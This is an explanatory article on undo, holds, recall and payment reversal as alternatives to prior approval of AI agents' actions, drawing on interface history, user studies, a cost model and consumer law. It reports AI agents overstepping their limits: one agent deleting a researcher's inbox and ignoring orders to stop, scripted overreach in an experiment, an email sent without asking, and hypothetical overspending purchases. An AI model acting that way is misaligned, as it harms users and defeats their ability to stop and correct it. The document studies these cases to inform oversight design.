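# Undo and reversibility as a substitute for prior approval of AI actions

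## Approving an action first and undoing it afterwards

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks for a user, such as editing files, sending messages, booking travel or making payments. Each request it makes to a tool is a tool call, and a task may take three tool calls or several hundred. Some of them will be wrong because the agent misunderstood what the user wanted or added a step nobody asked for.

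Prior approval protects the user by requiring a person to agree to an action before it happens. For example, an agent that proposes deleting forty old emails must wait for the user to accept a permission prompt. Another way to protect the user is to let the agent act at once and provide a way to reverse the action afterwards. This is commonly called "undo", but the word covers several mechanisms that protect the user to very different degrees.

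Prior approval works only if software enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Undo also depends on software, because an agent's promise to restore things is worth little if no system kept a copy.

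### Three kinds of undo

Holding means delaying an action's outside effect for a set time so that the user can cancel it. A familiar example is an email program that waits ten seconds after the user presses Send before sending the message. If she cancels within those ten seconds, the recipient never sees the message and there is nothing to repair. Holding resembles prior approval because the user can decide before the effect occurs, but if she does nothing, a held action goes ahead, while one that needs approval waits.

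Restoration means putting something back exactly as it was, using a saved copy or a history of changes. For example, dragging a deleted photograph out of the trash folder restores it. The deletion still took effect for a while, and recovery depends on the system having kept the old version.

Some effects cannot be reversed by restoring an earlier version. Compensation instead uses a second action to offset the first without erasing it. When a shopper returns a coat, for example, the refund is a second payment in the opposite direction, and the first payment stays on record. A correction sent after a mistaken message works the same way, and the recipients may well read both.

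An action's residue is whatever effects remain after the user undoes it. Cancelling a held email leaves none. Restoring a deleted file may leave some, if a colleague looked for it in the meantime and drew the wrong conclusion. Compensation almost always leaves some. The user can cancel, restore or compensate only for a limited time, called the undo window, which may be seconds for a held email and weeks for a purchase. A user who notices the error after the window closes is no better off than one who never had an undo button. No available step can ever remove the important effects of an irreversible action, such as disclosing a secret.

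### Where the idea comes from

Designers of user interfaces worked on this problem decades before AI agents existed. In *Direct Manipulation*, published in August 1983, Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tried to explain why a few computer programs inspired enthusiasm among their users when most did not. He found that in the programs people loved, the object of interest stayed visible, actions were quick, small and reversible, and users handled the object directly instead of typing commands. Part of the article came from his keynote address, *The future of interactive systems and the emergence of direct manipulation*, and the idea of rapid, incremental, reversible action already appears in that address's abstract.

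Shneiderman's leading example was the full-screen text editor. Many of these editors had an UNDO command that returned the text to its previous state, and he credited this with lowering users' anxiety about making mistakes or destroying a file. He saw the same benefit in a program that let people zoom through a plan of a company's offices. Anyone who entered the wrong room could back out with almost no effort and without embarrassment.

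Shneiderman later made reversal one of his "golden rules", a list that dates from 1985. In *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design* (Shneiderman, Plaisant and colleagues, 2016), the sixth rule is to permit easy reversal of actions. The unit of reversal may be a single action, a data-entry task or a complete group of actions. The rule on consistency still allows designers to require confirmation of the delete command, as an exception that they should keep rare.

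Other writers attacked confirmation itself. According to Salon's (2000) summary of *The Humane Interface*, Jef Raskin, who had started the Macintosh project at Apple, argued that people see the question "are you sure?" so often that they click OK out of habit, even when they should click Cancel. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), Platt compared the confirmation box to the boy who cried wolf and said he had never seen anyone use it to change their mind.

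Raskin's son Aza set out the argument in 2007 in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. Habits form whether or not anyone wants them to. After enough repetitions, closing a window and clicking OK become one gesture, which the user finishes before thinking. Making the warning louder only leads users to dismiss it faster, to get away from it. The online game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, which nobody can do by reflex. Raskin thought this failed too, because typing the name takes attention away from deciding whether to delete the character. He recommended dropping the warning and keeping the work recoverable. His model was Gmail, which moved a deleted message to the trash at once and showed a link for bringing it back.

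Raskin offered no measurements, and his rule was narrower than its slogan suggested because he was writing about people throwing away their own work. In the comments under the article, one reader asked what undo should mean in a shared document when somebody else has already typed where the deleted text had been. Another objected that any delay on outgoing email would annoy people who use it for urgent business. A defender of the rule answered a worry about storage space by saying that undo need not last long, because people who destroy their work almost always realise it within a second or two.

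That last answer is plausible for a person at a keyboard but much less so for the user of an agent. The person at the keyboard knows what she just did because she did it herself and the screen shows the result. Shneiderman asked for reversible actions and visible results together. An agent may make sixty tool calls while its user is away, and she has to find the bad one before she can undo it.

### Why designers want fewer approvals

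Part of the reason is that approvals take time. Participants in an experiment by Yan spent about eight seconds on each permission prompt. At that pace, approving 300 tool calls for one task would take forty minutes, and the user could have done many tasks herself in that time.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, conclude that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. They want people to make decisions at chosen points, depending on the action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. They also hold that being able to interrupt an agent includes being able to reverse what it has done. They cite a Google Cloud proposal for an "agent undo stack", which groups an agent's actions so that a user can reverse each group as a unit, like the "complete group of actions"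 in the golden rules.

The other part of the reason is approval fatigue, the habit people form of accepting permission requests without reading them after seeing many. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent stop paying close attention over time to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97% of the agent's prompts, but most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show whether users approved them out of habit or good judgement.

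Even an attentive user may have little information on which to judge an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Undo has an advantage even when the user is not fatigued, because it lets them judge an action after seeing its result rather than before.

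Software makers have tried to cut the number of prompts without giving up approval, most simply with an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. A more refined idea is for the agent to learn from the user's past decisions, so that if she always approves web searches, it may stop asking about them. But a long run of approvals is poor evidence of what she wants, because she may be approving out of tiredness. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes under pressure to deliver.

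### An experiment on what people approve

Yan tested how well people use the power to approve an assistant's actions. In an August 2026 experiment, 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. The assistant took 18 actions, 11 of which were required by the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning steps outside the task: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, announcing the trip in public, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

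Participants worked under one of three permission systems. Some had to allow or deny every action. For others, a language model had already reviewed the actions, letting eight run and leaving ten for the participant to decide, including all seven overreaches. The rest began by writing rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask or never act in each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

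| | Approval for every action | Screening by a model | Rules written by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| All overreach blocked | about 60% | about 54% | about 40% |

Rule-writers did worst, which Yan had not expected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions through prompts, and they approved 66.8% of the overreaches they saw. That figure overrepresents more permissive participants, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. Yan labels this comparison exploratory. After the random assignment, Yan also recruited more people for the rule-writing system alone, but the result was similar without them.

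Not every approved overreach was a mistake, either. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 allowed the call to the airport, which cost nothing and might have helped. Without that call, their approval rate falls from 40% to about 32%. However, Yan had asked everyone beforehand how the assistant should handle these kinds of actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer was asked to approve an action after earlier answering "never", and in 24 of those cases they approved it. The study does not establish why. They may have reconsidered, or they may have been laxer than they would be with their own bank account, since no real money or data were at stake.

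In the experiment, people who saw few prompts, written in plain language, still let through about two overreaches in five at best. This is more awkward for prior approval than approval fatigue, which the experiment does not measure. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes is a light load, and the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. Fatigue would presumably make reviewers miss more, and rarity might too. Seven of the 18 scripted actions were out of bounds, and a reviewer who meets one bad action in fifty has less reason to stay alert. Participants did not notice the weakness, and they reported high control under all three systems, with no reliable difference between them.

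### An illustrative cost comparison

A small model with invented figures shows what the choice between approval and undo depends on. The average cost per action is

Approval: a + p·m·L

Undo: v + p·[(1 − s)·r + s·L]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that an action is wrong | 0.02 |
| L | loss if a wrong action stands | $200 |
| a | cost of one permission prompt | $0.50 |
| m | share of wrong actions that the user approves anyway | 0.40 |
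| v | cost of checking afterwards | $0.10 |
| r | cost of reversing, including harm done meanwhile | $5 |
| s | share of wrong actions not caught or not reversible | varies |

Only m is based on data, the 40.3% that Yan found among people who ruled on every action. With these values, approval costs $2.10 an action, of which $1.60 comes from wrong actions that the user approved. Undo costs $0.59 an action if one wrong action in ten is not undone (s = 0.10). If no wrong actions are undone (s = 1), it costs $4.10, which is the cost of having no protection plus the cost of the wasted checking. The two arrangements cost the same when s is near 0.49, so on these figures undo can fail for almost half of all wrong actions and still match approval.

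The margin is that large because the reviewer approves too many wrong actions. If she caught them all, approval would cost $0.50, slightly less than the $0.59 for undo. Approval would remain cheaper only if she missed fewer than about 2% of the wrong actions. The cost of a prompt matters less. Eight seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour comes to about seven cents, so $0.50 makes sense only if it includes the cost of the interruption. Setting a to seven cents lowers the cost of approval to $1.67, still well above undo.

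The model also uses the same error rate, p, for both arrangements. If easy reversal made users give hastier instructions, p would be higher under undo. With s at 0.10, p would have to rise from 2% to about 8% before undo lost its advantage.

A more serious problem with using a single value for L is that irreversible actions may also put the most money at risk. Suppose one action in ten is irreversible and puts $2,000 at risk, while the others put $200 at risk and users catch and reverse every error in them. Requiring approval for everything then costs $3.54 an action and relying on undo for everything costs $4.19, which reverses the earlier ranking. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions and relying on undo for the rest costs $1.83.

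*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a mixture. Routine, reversible actions run without interruption. Medium-risk actions are held briefly, for example for thirty seconds, while the user is notified and can cancel. High-risk, costly or irreversible actions wait for approval. Yan likewise suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. In the example, an irreversible action that the software mistakes for a reversible one costs $40.10 on average, compared with $16.50 if the user had seen a prompt.

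## Delayed email sending

Gmail, Google's email service, has offered a feature called Undo Send since 2009, which holds a message for a few seconds before sending it. Despite its name, the feature does not bring back a message that has already been sent.

When a user presses Send, Gmail holds the message for a set period before sending it. During this period, a notice at the bottom of the screen already reads "Message sent" beside an Undo link, as Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* explains. If the user clicks the link in time, Gmail reopens the message as a draft, which the user can correct or discard. Otherwise, Gmail sends the message when the period ends and cannot get it back.

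Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*, introduced the feature as an experiment that held emails for five seconds. Leggett, a designer at Google, had sent an email to the wrong Larry and wondered why he could undo almost everything in Gmail except sending. He theorized that five seconds would be enough to catch most regrettable emails, such as those with a forgotten attachment. He gave no figures but said the feature had saved him several times. If a user closed the browser during the five seconds, Gmail would still send the message.

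Google soon lengthened the window to 20 seconds and, a month later, to 30, according to The Next Web's *Gmail's "Undo Send" will now let you "undo" up to 30 seconds* (2010). Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web* (2015) announced that the experiment had become a regular setting, though it stayed off for people who had not already been using it. According to Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023), users now get five seconds by default and can choose 10, 20 or 30 instead, the same maximum as in 2010.

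### Recall after delivery

Outlook, Microsoft's email program, has a Recall Message command that works after delivery. When the sender opens a sent message and chooses the command, Outlook sends a recall message to every recipient. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, Microsoft's servers intercept the recall message and try to delete the original from each mailbox. If a mailbox is unavailable, the servers keep trying for up to 24 hours before they record a failure. The sender receives a report showing where the recall succeeded, failed or is still pending.

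Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports that the older version of message recall succeeded 40% of the time on average, while its replacement succeeds over 90% of the time. The older version could not recall a message that the recipient had already read, and it worked only while the recipient had Outlook for Windows open. In a comment below the announcement, Microsoft explained that the first figure came from tens of millions of recalls and the second from several months of use by its own employees. Recall is probably easier among people who work for one company and keep their mail on its own servers.

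The success rate also includes messages that recipients had already opened, which the new version can delete. Microsoft attributes part of the improvement to this ability. If an employee opens a list of her colleagues' salaries and the message is deleted five minutes later, the recall counts as a success, but she still knows the salaries. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) excludes irreversible external effects, such as this disclosure, from what a system may claim to restore.

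Recall also does not remove copies that a recipient forwarded by hand. Some recipients were puzzled when a message they had read disappeared without explanation, so Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) introduced a recall notice for them, which is off unless an administrator turns it on.

For years, message recall worked only between people in the same organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) describes an option that lets one organisation accept recalls from another, and by 18 August Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026) listed it as rolling out. An administrator at the receiving organisation must switch it on and name each trusted outside organisation. Messages sent to Gmail addresses still cannot be recalled.

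By default, an Outlook sender can try to recall a message up to 365 days old, a much longer window than Gmail's. But holding a message before sending it works for every recipient, whatever email service they use, because none of them has received it yet. According to Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message*, the company's consumer email service offers a hold of 5 or 10 seconds but no recall.

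Once a message can no longer be held or recalled, its effects can only be compensated for. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent's interface show clearly when an email can no longer be undone and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up message.

### When an agent sends the message

Leggett's five-second delay suits a sender who has just written the message herself. A user whose agent wrote the message needs longer, because she has to open it, read it and compare it with what she wanted, and she may be in a meeting when the agent sends it.

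In August 2026 Anthropic let its assistant Claude send messages through a user's Gmail account. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*, Claude asks for approval by default, but on business plans the account's owner can let members turn that off. 9to5Google pointed out that, with approval turned off, a user who asks Claude to reply to an email may not see the reply before Claude sends it.

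Gmail's hold may not protect such messages. Google's instructions cover mail that a person sends from a browser or the Gmail app, where she can see the Undo link. Connecting other software can also remove the link. Playbooks, a browser extension that works with Gmail, disables the cancel option when users turn on its tracking and integration features, and its support page describes this as expected behaviour.

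Some email services let the agent cancel a send. Anthropic's *Superhuman Mail*, a connector between Claude and another email program, includes one tool for sending a draft and another for undoing the send. This is convenient if the user notices a mistake and tells the agent to stop. The user also needs a cancel button that works without the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood the task has no reason to cancel and may ignore an order to stop, as the agent in Yan's inbox example did.

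### Twelve messages in thirty seconds

An agent can also finish many messages at once. Suppose it places 12 invitations in a 30-second hold at the same time. If the user sees the notice immediately and needs 15 seconds to check each message, she can check two before the hold ends, and the other ten go out unchecked. If exactly one of the 12 is wrong and she checks them in random order, she has a one in six chance of finding it in time. With Gmail's default hold of five seconds, she would not finish checking even one.

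For her to check the whole batch, the hold must last at least

d + N·t

where d is the time before she starts reading, N is the number of messages and t is the time she needs for each. If she starts at once, 12 messages at 15 seconds each require a hold of three minutes. If she is away for the first 20 minutes, they require 23.

Software can make a batch of emails easier to review without a longer hold. If the agent puts 12 invitations into the 30-second hold one at a time, 15 seconds apart, a user who is present can keep up, and the last invitation leaves three minutes and 15 seconds after the first one entered. A button that cancels the whole batch helps when the errors have a common cause. For example, if the agent attached last year's price list to every invitation, the user only has to read one to know to cancel them all. The button helps much less when a single invitation is addressed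 to the wrong Larry, because the user still has to find it.

### Longer holds, batch review and drafts

A longer hold gives an absent user more time to catch wrong messages, but it also delays correct ones. At the 2% error rate in the earlier cost comparison, it delays 49 correct messages for every wrong one. The delays add up when the agent is corresponding with someone. Suppose the user checks the agent's outgoing mail once an hour, and arranging a visit takes four messages from the agent. Because a message may enter the hold just after a check, the hold must last an hour to guarantee that the user can see each message before it is sent. Four such holds add four hours to the exchange.

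| Length of hold | Chance that she looks before a message leaves | Delay added to the whole exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | under 1% | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | about 17% | 40 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 100% | 4 hours |

Gmail's longest hold is therefore almost useless to this user, while a hold long enough for her to reliably see the email before it goes out makes the agent slow to reply. Whether a four-hour delay matters depends on the message. A monthly newsletter can wait, but if the agent writes at 1:30 to accept a 2:00 appointment, a one-hour hold delivers the acceptance at 2:30. A "send now" button lets the user release emails early, so they wait the full time only while she is away.

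Batch review collects the agent's messages and shows them to the user together, at times she has chosen. With a review every four hours, a message waits two hours on average. Reading the messages takes as long as before, but she is interrupted less often. She may also notice errors that are not visible in any single message, such as twelve emails that each offer a different customer the last place on a course. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual requests, with an approval screen that links each request to the earlier actions it builds on.

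An agent can also save an email as a draft instead of sending it. Anthropic's *Gmail*, which describes Claude's Gmail connector, lists separate tools for creating a draft and for sending a message. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool that saves an agent's draft in the user's account, although the draft cannot yet include attachments. The user then reads the draft in her usual email program and presses Send herself. The email is delayed until she does this, and is never sent if she forgets.

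Leaving an email as a draft for the user to send is a form of prior approval, even if no permission prompt appears, because the email stays unsent if the user does nothing. A hold of any length also becomes prior approval if the software won't send the email until the user agrees, whether the button is labeled "release" or "approve". Batch review counts as a hold only if unread emails are sent automatically at the end of the day; otherwise it is prior approval.

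A countdown that begins only when the user opens the message is partway between prior approval and a countdown that begins automatically. The message cannot be sent until she opens it, but after that it is sent unless she cancels it, even if the phone rings and she never reads it. This has the main drawback of prior approval, because mail piles up while she is away, and it provides weaker evidence that she agreed.

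### A study of an email sent without asking

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) is a small study of how people react when an agent sends an email on its own. In it, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The students asked OpenClaw to find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents, draft and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan a two-day schedule, and identify the right version of an assignment to submit. The documents were invented, and the email went to a test account.

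After each task the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5. The email and the assignment check came out very differently.

| Average rating | Email to the professor | Assignment check |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 3.70 | 4.80 |
| Trust in the agent | 3.10 | 3.80 |
| Wanting it to ask before acting | 4.65 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, because a mistake could lead to a student handing in the wrong file for a grade. Yet of the five tasks, this was the one where students least wanted to be asked for approval. The agent only named a file, which the student could look at before submitting, whereas in the email task the message had already been sent.

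The students also wrote down what seemed most confusing or risky about each task. For the email, all 20 remarked that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The question invited complaints, but it is striking that everyone made the same one. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review in case there was something to add or leave out.

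Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without her explicit authorisation. They found a milder form in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder. However, the email task received the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the lost trust may reflect what the agent wrote rather than the lack of authorisation.

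The study cannot show that irreversibility caused the difference. The email was both irreversible and visible to another person, while the assignment check stayed between the student and the agent. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility. They also classify the assignment check as irreversible, although the agent never submitted the file, which would have been the irreversible step. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so the email was always the first time they saw the agent do something beyond the screen.

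The study also did not offer anyone a hold before sending. OpenClaw sent the email immediately, so the students could compare that only with being asked first. At the end, 15 of the 20 wanted better previews before actions and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. A hold that displays the message would provide a preview without requiring confirmation, and it might have satisfied some of them. They were sitting at the screen with a single email to check, and a short hold works best in that situation. Their wish to be asked is also not evidence that they would have caught a bad email, since participants in Yan's experiment approved a lot of overreach even when a prompt showed it to them.

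## Payment reversal and cancellation periods

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, whether the user can get a refund depends on how the agent paid and which reasons for cancelling the law accepts. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the US law firm Proskauer, describes several hypothetical purchases of this kind. In one, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. In another, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair from the UK for £250.

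In one version of the shoe purchase, a woman in London tells her agent to buy running shoes for under £100, and it buys a £250 pair from an online shop. The shoes arrive on time and match their description. Nobody has stolen her card or deceived her, so the only mistake is the agent's.

### The same shoes by card, bank transfer and cryptocurrency

If the agent paid by card, the cardholder can ask the issuing bank to dispute the payment. This is called a chargeback, and card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set the rules. The issuing bank claims the money from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the claim with evidence such as proof of delivery, and if the banks cannot agree, the network decides. For most complaints, the issuing bank has 120 days from the payment or the expected delivery to file the claim. A shop that loses gives up the payment and usually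 owes its payment processor a fee.

However, the cardholder needs an accepted reason. The main ones are fraud, processing errors, goods that never arrived or did not match their description, and refunds the shop owed but did not pay. None of these applies to the £250 shoes. She could claim that she never authorised the payment, but she gave the agent her card details and told it to buy shoes. In a similar case, US debit card rules make a customer who gives someone her card responsible for whatever that person spends, even beyond the limit they agreed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The comparison does not help her, although legislators wrote those rules with people in mind and a court might treat software differently.

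Card disputes become more useful once a buyer has a right to return what she bought. If she sends back a pair of shoes under the shop's own policy and the shop keeps the money, the missing refund is itself grounds for a chargeback.

Suppose instead that the agent paid by instant bank transfer. In the UK the money usually arrives within seconds. Her bank can ask the shop to return it, but cannot take it back if the shop refuses. UK law requires the bank to refund a payment the customer did not authorise. According to the text of the rule published by Better Regulation, a legal information service, the bank must do so by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. A customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, but she faces the same difficulty as with the card, because she asked for the purchase.

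Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The duty covers transfers through the Faster Payments system, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's consultation *Authorised Push Payment Fraud*. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, up to £85,000 per claim. The shoe shop did not trick anyone, so the duty does not help her either. If the agent had entered the wrong account number, her bank would have to make reasonable efforts to recover the money but would not have to replace it.

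Payments in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin don't go through a bank. Once the network has recorded a payment, only the recipient can return the money, by making another transfer. Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, presented this as an advantage in the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, because irreversible payments protect sellers from fraud. Nakamoto suggested that buyers could protect themselves through escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer has the goods, but someone has to arrange this before the agent pays. Some companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but they normally do so at the request of police or a court, not because a customer regrets a purchase.

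| | Card | Instant UK bank transfer | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse the payment | The card issuer, through the network | The recipient; the payer's bank must refund some losses | The recipient |
| Time limit | Usually 120 days | 13 months to report an unauthorised payment or a scam | None applies |
| Accepted reasons | Fraud, errors, missing or misdescribed goods, unpaid refunds | No authorisation, or a scam that meets the rules | None |
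| Who bears the cost of a successful claim | Usually the shop | The banks | The recipient, if it agrees |
| Does an agent's wrong choice qualify? | Probably not | Probably not | No |

The card gives her the most protection against a dishonest shop. But if her own agent makes the wrong choice, she has to ask the shop for a refund under all three routes, unless the law lets her cancel for any reason.

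### Fourteen days to change one's mind

European Union law gives consumers such a right for most things they buy online. The Consumer Rights Directive, in the text on EUR-Lex (2022), allows a buyer 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. The period starts when the buyer receives the goods or, for services, on the day she agrees to the contract. The UK kept a similar 14-day right after it left the EU.

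The buyer needs no reason to withdraw, so she can do so whether the agent chose badly, misunderstood her or ignored a price limit. She only has to notice the purchase in time and tell the seller clearly that she is withdrawing. She does not have to prove what she told the agent, as she would in a dispute about authorisation.

Withdrawal compensates the buyer but does not fully undo the purchase, so she can still lose money. Suppose the shoes cost €290 and the agent chose express delivery for €15 when standard delivery cost €5. The seller must refund the price of the shoes and €5 for delivery, but not the extra €10. If return postage costs €8 and the seller has not offered to pay it, she loses €18. The seller can also deduct money if she handled the shoes more than she needed to inspect them. She should be able to try them on indoors without a deduction, but not run a marathon in them.

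The seller has 14 days from the buyer's notice of withdrawal to refund her, but may wait until the shoes come back or she proves she has sent them. The directive also requires the seller to tell her, before she buys, about her right to withdraw. If the seller doesn't, the withdrawal period can run for another 12 months. An agent complicates this duty, because it may read the seller's notice at the checkout and never mention it to her.

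Another rule might protect the consumer without her having to withdraw from the contract. EU law, as published on EUR-Lex, requires sellers to label the order button "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, and to ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation. Otherwise the contract does not bind her. It is unclear whether a click by her AI agent counts as her own acknowledgement. If it doesn't, she might not be bound by many purchases she never saw, but shops would also have good reason to refuse orders from agents.

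The right to withdraw has many exceptions, and several cover purchases people would want an agent to make. A buyer cannot withdraw from hotel bookings, car rentals, catering or leisure services for specific dates. The same applies to personalised goods, food that spoils quickly and purchases at public auctions. A buyer also loses the right once she has unsealed software or a recording. For downloads, she loses it when delivery begins, if she agreed to this in advance and the seller confirmed it. Proskauer imagines an agent that books a hotel in Queens for a conference in lower Manhattan because the room is cheaper. If an agent made an equivalent mistake in the EU, the buyer could not use the right to withdraw to cancel the booking.

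The right to withdraw from financial purchases has exceptions too. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from many financial services bought at a distance. It excludes shares, foreign exchange and other products whose price moves with the market during that period. Otherwise a buyer could keep shares that rose and return those that fell. This right would therefore not undo the mistake in another of Proskauer's examples, in which an agent invents a ticker symbol and buys shares in the wrong company. The directive also excludes travel insurance lasting less than a month, which probably includes the insurance in Yan's experiment if someone bought it in the EU.

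### A button for withdrawing

Since 19 June 2026, a buyer in the EU has also been able to withdraw from a purchase through the website or app where she made it. *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026), from ECC-Net, a network of European consumer advice centres, announced the date beforehand, and *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*, by the lawyer De Smedt, confirms that the rule has applied since then. Pinsent Masons' *‘Withdrawal button’ rule set to impact e-commerce in the EU* reported in the week of 19 June that most EU countries had already written the rule into national law.

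The seller must provide a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, that stays prominent and available throughout the withdrawal period. The buyer gives or confirms her name, the contract and an electronic address for the acknowledgement. She then presses a separate button marked "confirm withdrawal", and the seller sends her the acknowledgement with the date and time. This puts a confirmation prompt on the undo function itself, which, according to the Council of the EU's text, prevents people from withdrawing by accident. Raskin's objection to such prompts probably has less force here, because few people withdraw from contracts often enough to form a habit.

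The directive is meant to make withdrawing as easy as buying, but an agent can make buying much easier than withdrawing. The user may not know which shop the agent used or have an account there. A useful agent would therefore give her a list of its purchases, with the last day for withdrawal and a link to the withdrawal function beside each one. If the agent can also use that function, she can ask it to cancel an order, although it might misunderstand that request too. The two-step confirmation gives little protection if the agent presses both buttons.

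### When a bank can hold a payment

UK banks have a limited power to delay payments, but a customer cannot require them to use it. The barristers Evans and Patel (2024) explained in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* that, until 2024, a bank generally had to carry out a valid payment order even after warning the customer of possible fraud. New rules took effect on 30 October 2024. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a bank may delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, but for no longer than necessary.

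According to the government's explanatory memorandum, available on Better Regulation, money must in most cases reach the recipient's account by the end of the business day after the bank receives the order. The bank can delay the payment only if it has established grounds for suspicion by that deadline. It then has up to 72 more hours to contact the customer or a relevant third party, such as the police. If the order arrives on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds and can hold the money until Friday. The bank must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes the customer, whether or not it eventually sends the payment.

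TLT's *Legislative changes impacting payment account terms and processes* notes that the power covers only sterling payments within the UK that do not go through the payee. It therefore excludes card purchases. It would not stop the transfer for the £250 shoes either, because an agent's misunderstanding is not fraud by another person.

The bank's power to hold a transfer could help if a criminal's fake website tricked the agent into paying, because the bank would then have a reason to stop and ask the customer about it. But the question has to reach the customer. If the bank sends it to an inbox that the agent manages, the agent may reply that the payment is genuine, since it believed so when it paid.

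### Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

In the United States, a 1999 provision comes closer to addressing software that makes mistakes. It is part of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted with minor variations, according to Proskauer. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. This covers a shop's checkout software and, arguably, a modern AI agent.

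The Act makes the user responsible for such software in most cases. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms. According to the Act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A woman who tells her agent to buy shoes has therefore probably agreed to whatever contract it makes with the shop.

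Section 10, which the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* reproduces as state law, contains an exception for errors. An individual may cancel the effect of an error she made while dealing with another person's electronic agent if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly tell the other person about the error and say that she did not intend to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return what she received, and she must not have used or benefited from it. The two sides cannot remove this protection by contract.

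The comments give the example of a buyer who wants 100 widgets but types 1,000. If the seller's software accepts the order without giving her a chance to correct it, she may be able to cancel. If the software shows her the order and asks her to confirm it, she has no special right to cancel under section 10. The drafters wanted to encourage sellers to add this confirmation step.

This right probably does not cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent. It applies to errors that an individual makes in dealing with the other side's software, and in the shoe purchase the error arose in the buyer's own software. Under the official comments, errors by electronic agents fall outside this provision and are left to the rest of section 10 or to ordinary contract law. The buyer could argue that her unclear instruction was itself the error, but she gave it to her own agent, not the shop's. Most shops also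 show a summary before payment, which gives the agent a chance to correct the order even if the buyer never sees the summary.

A less familiar part of section 10 may be more promising. If the two sides agree to use a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that side may cancel the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. According to the comments, this covers machine errors as well as human ones. Suppose the buyer and the shop agree that the shop will check every order against a price limit she has signed. Her agent sends the $100 limit with an order for $300 shoes, and the shop skips the check. She could then reasonably argue for cancelling, but section 10 requires an error "in a transmission", and a court might decide that the agent's bad choice was not one.

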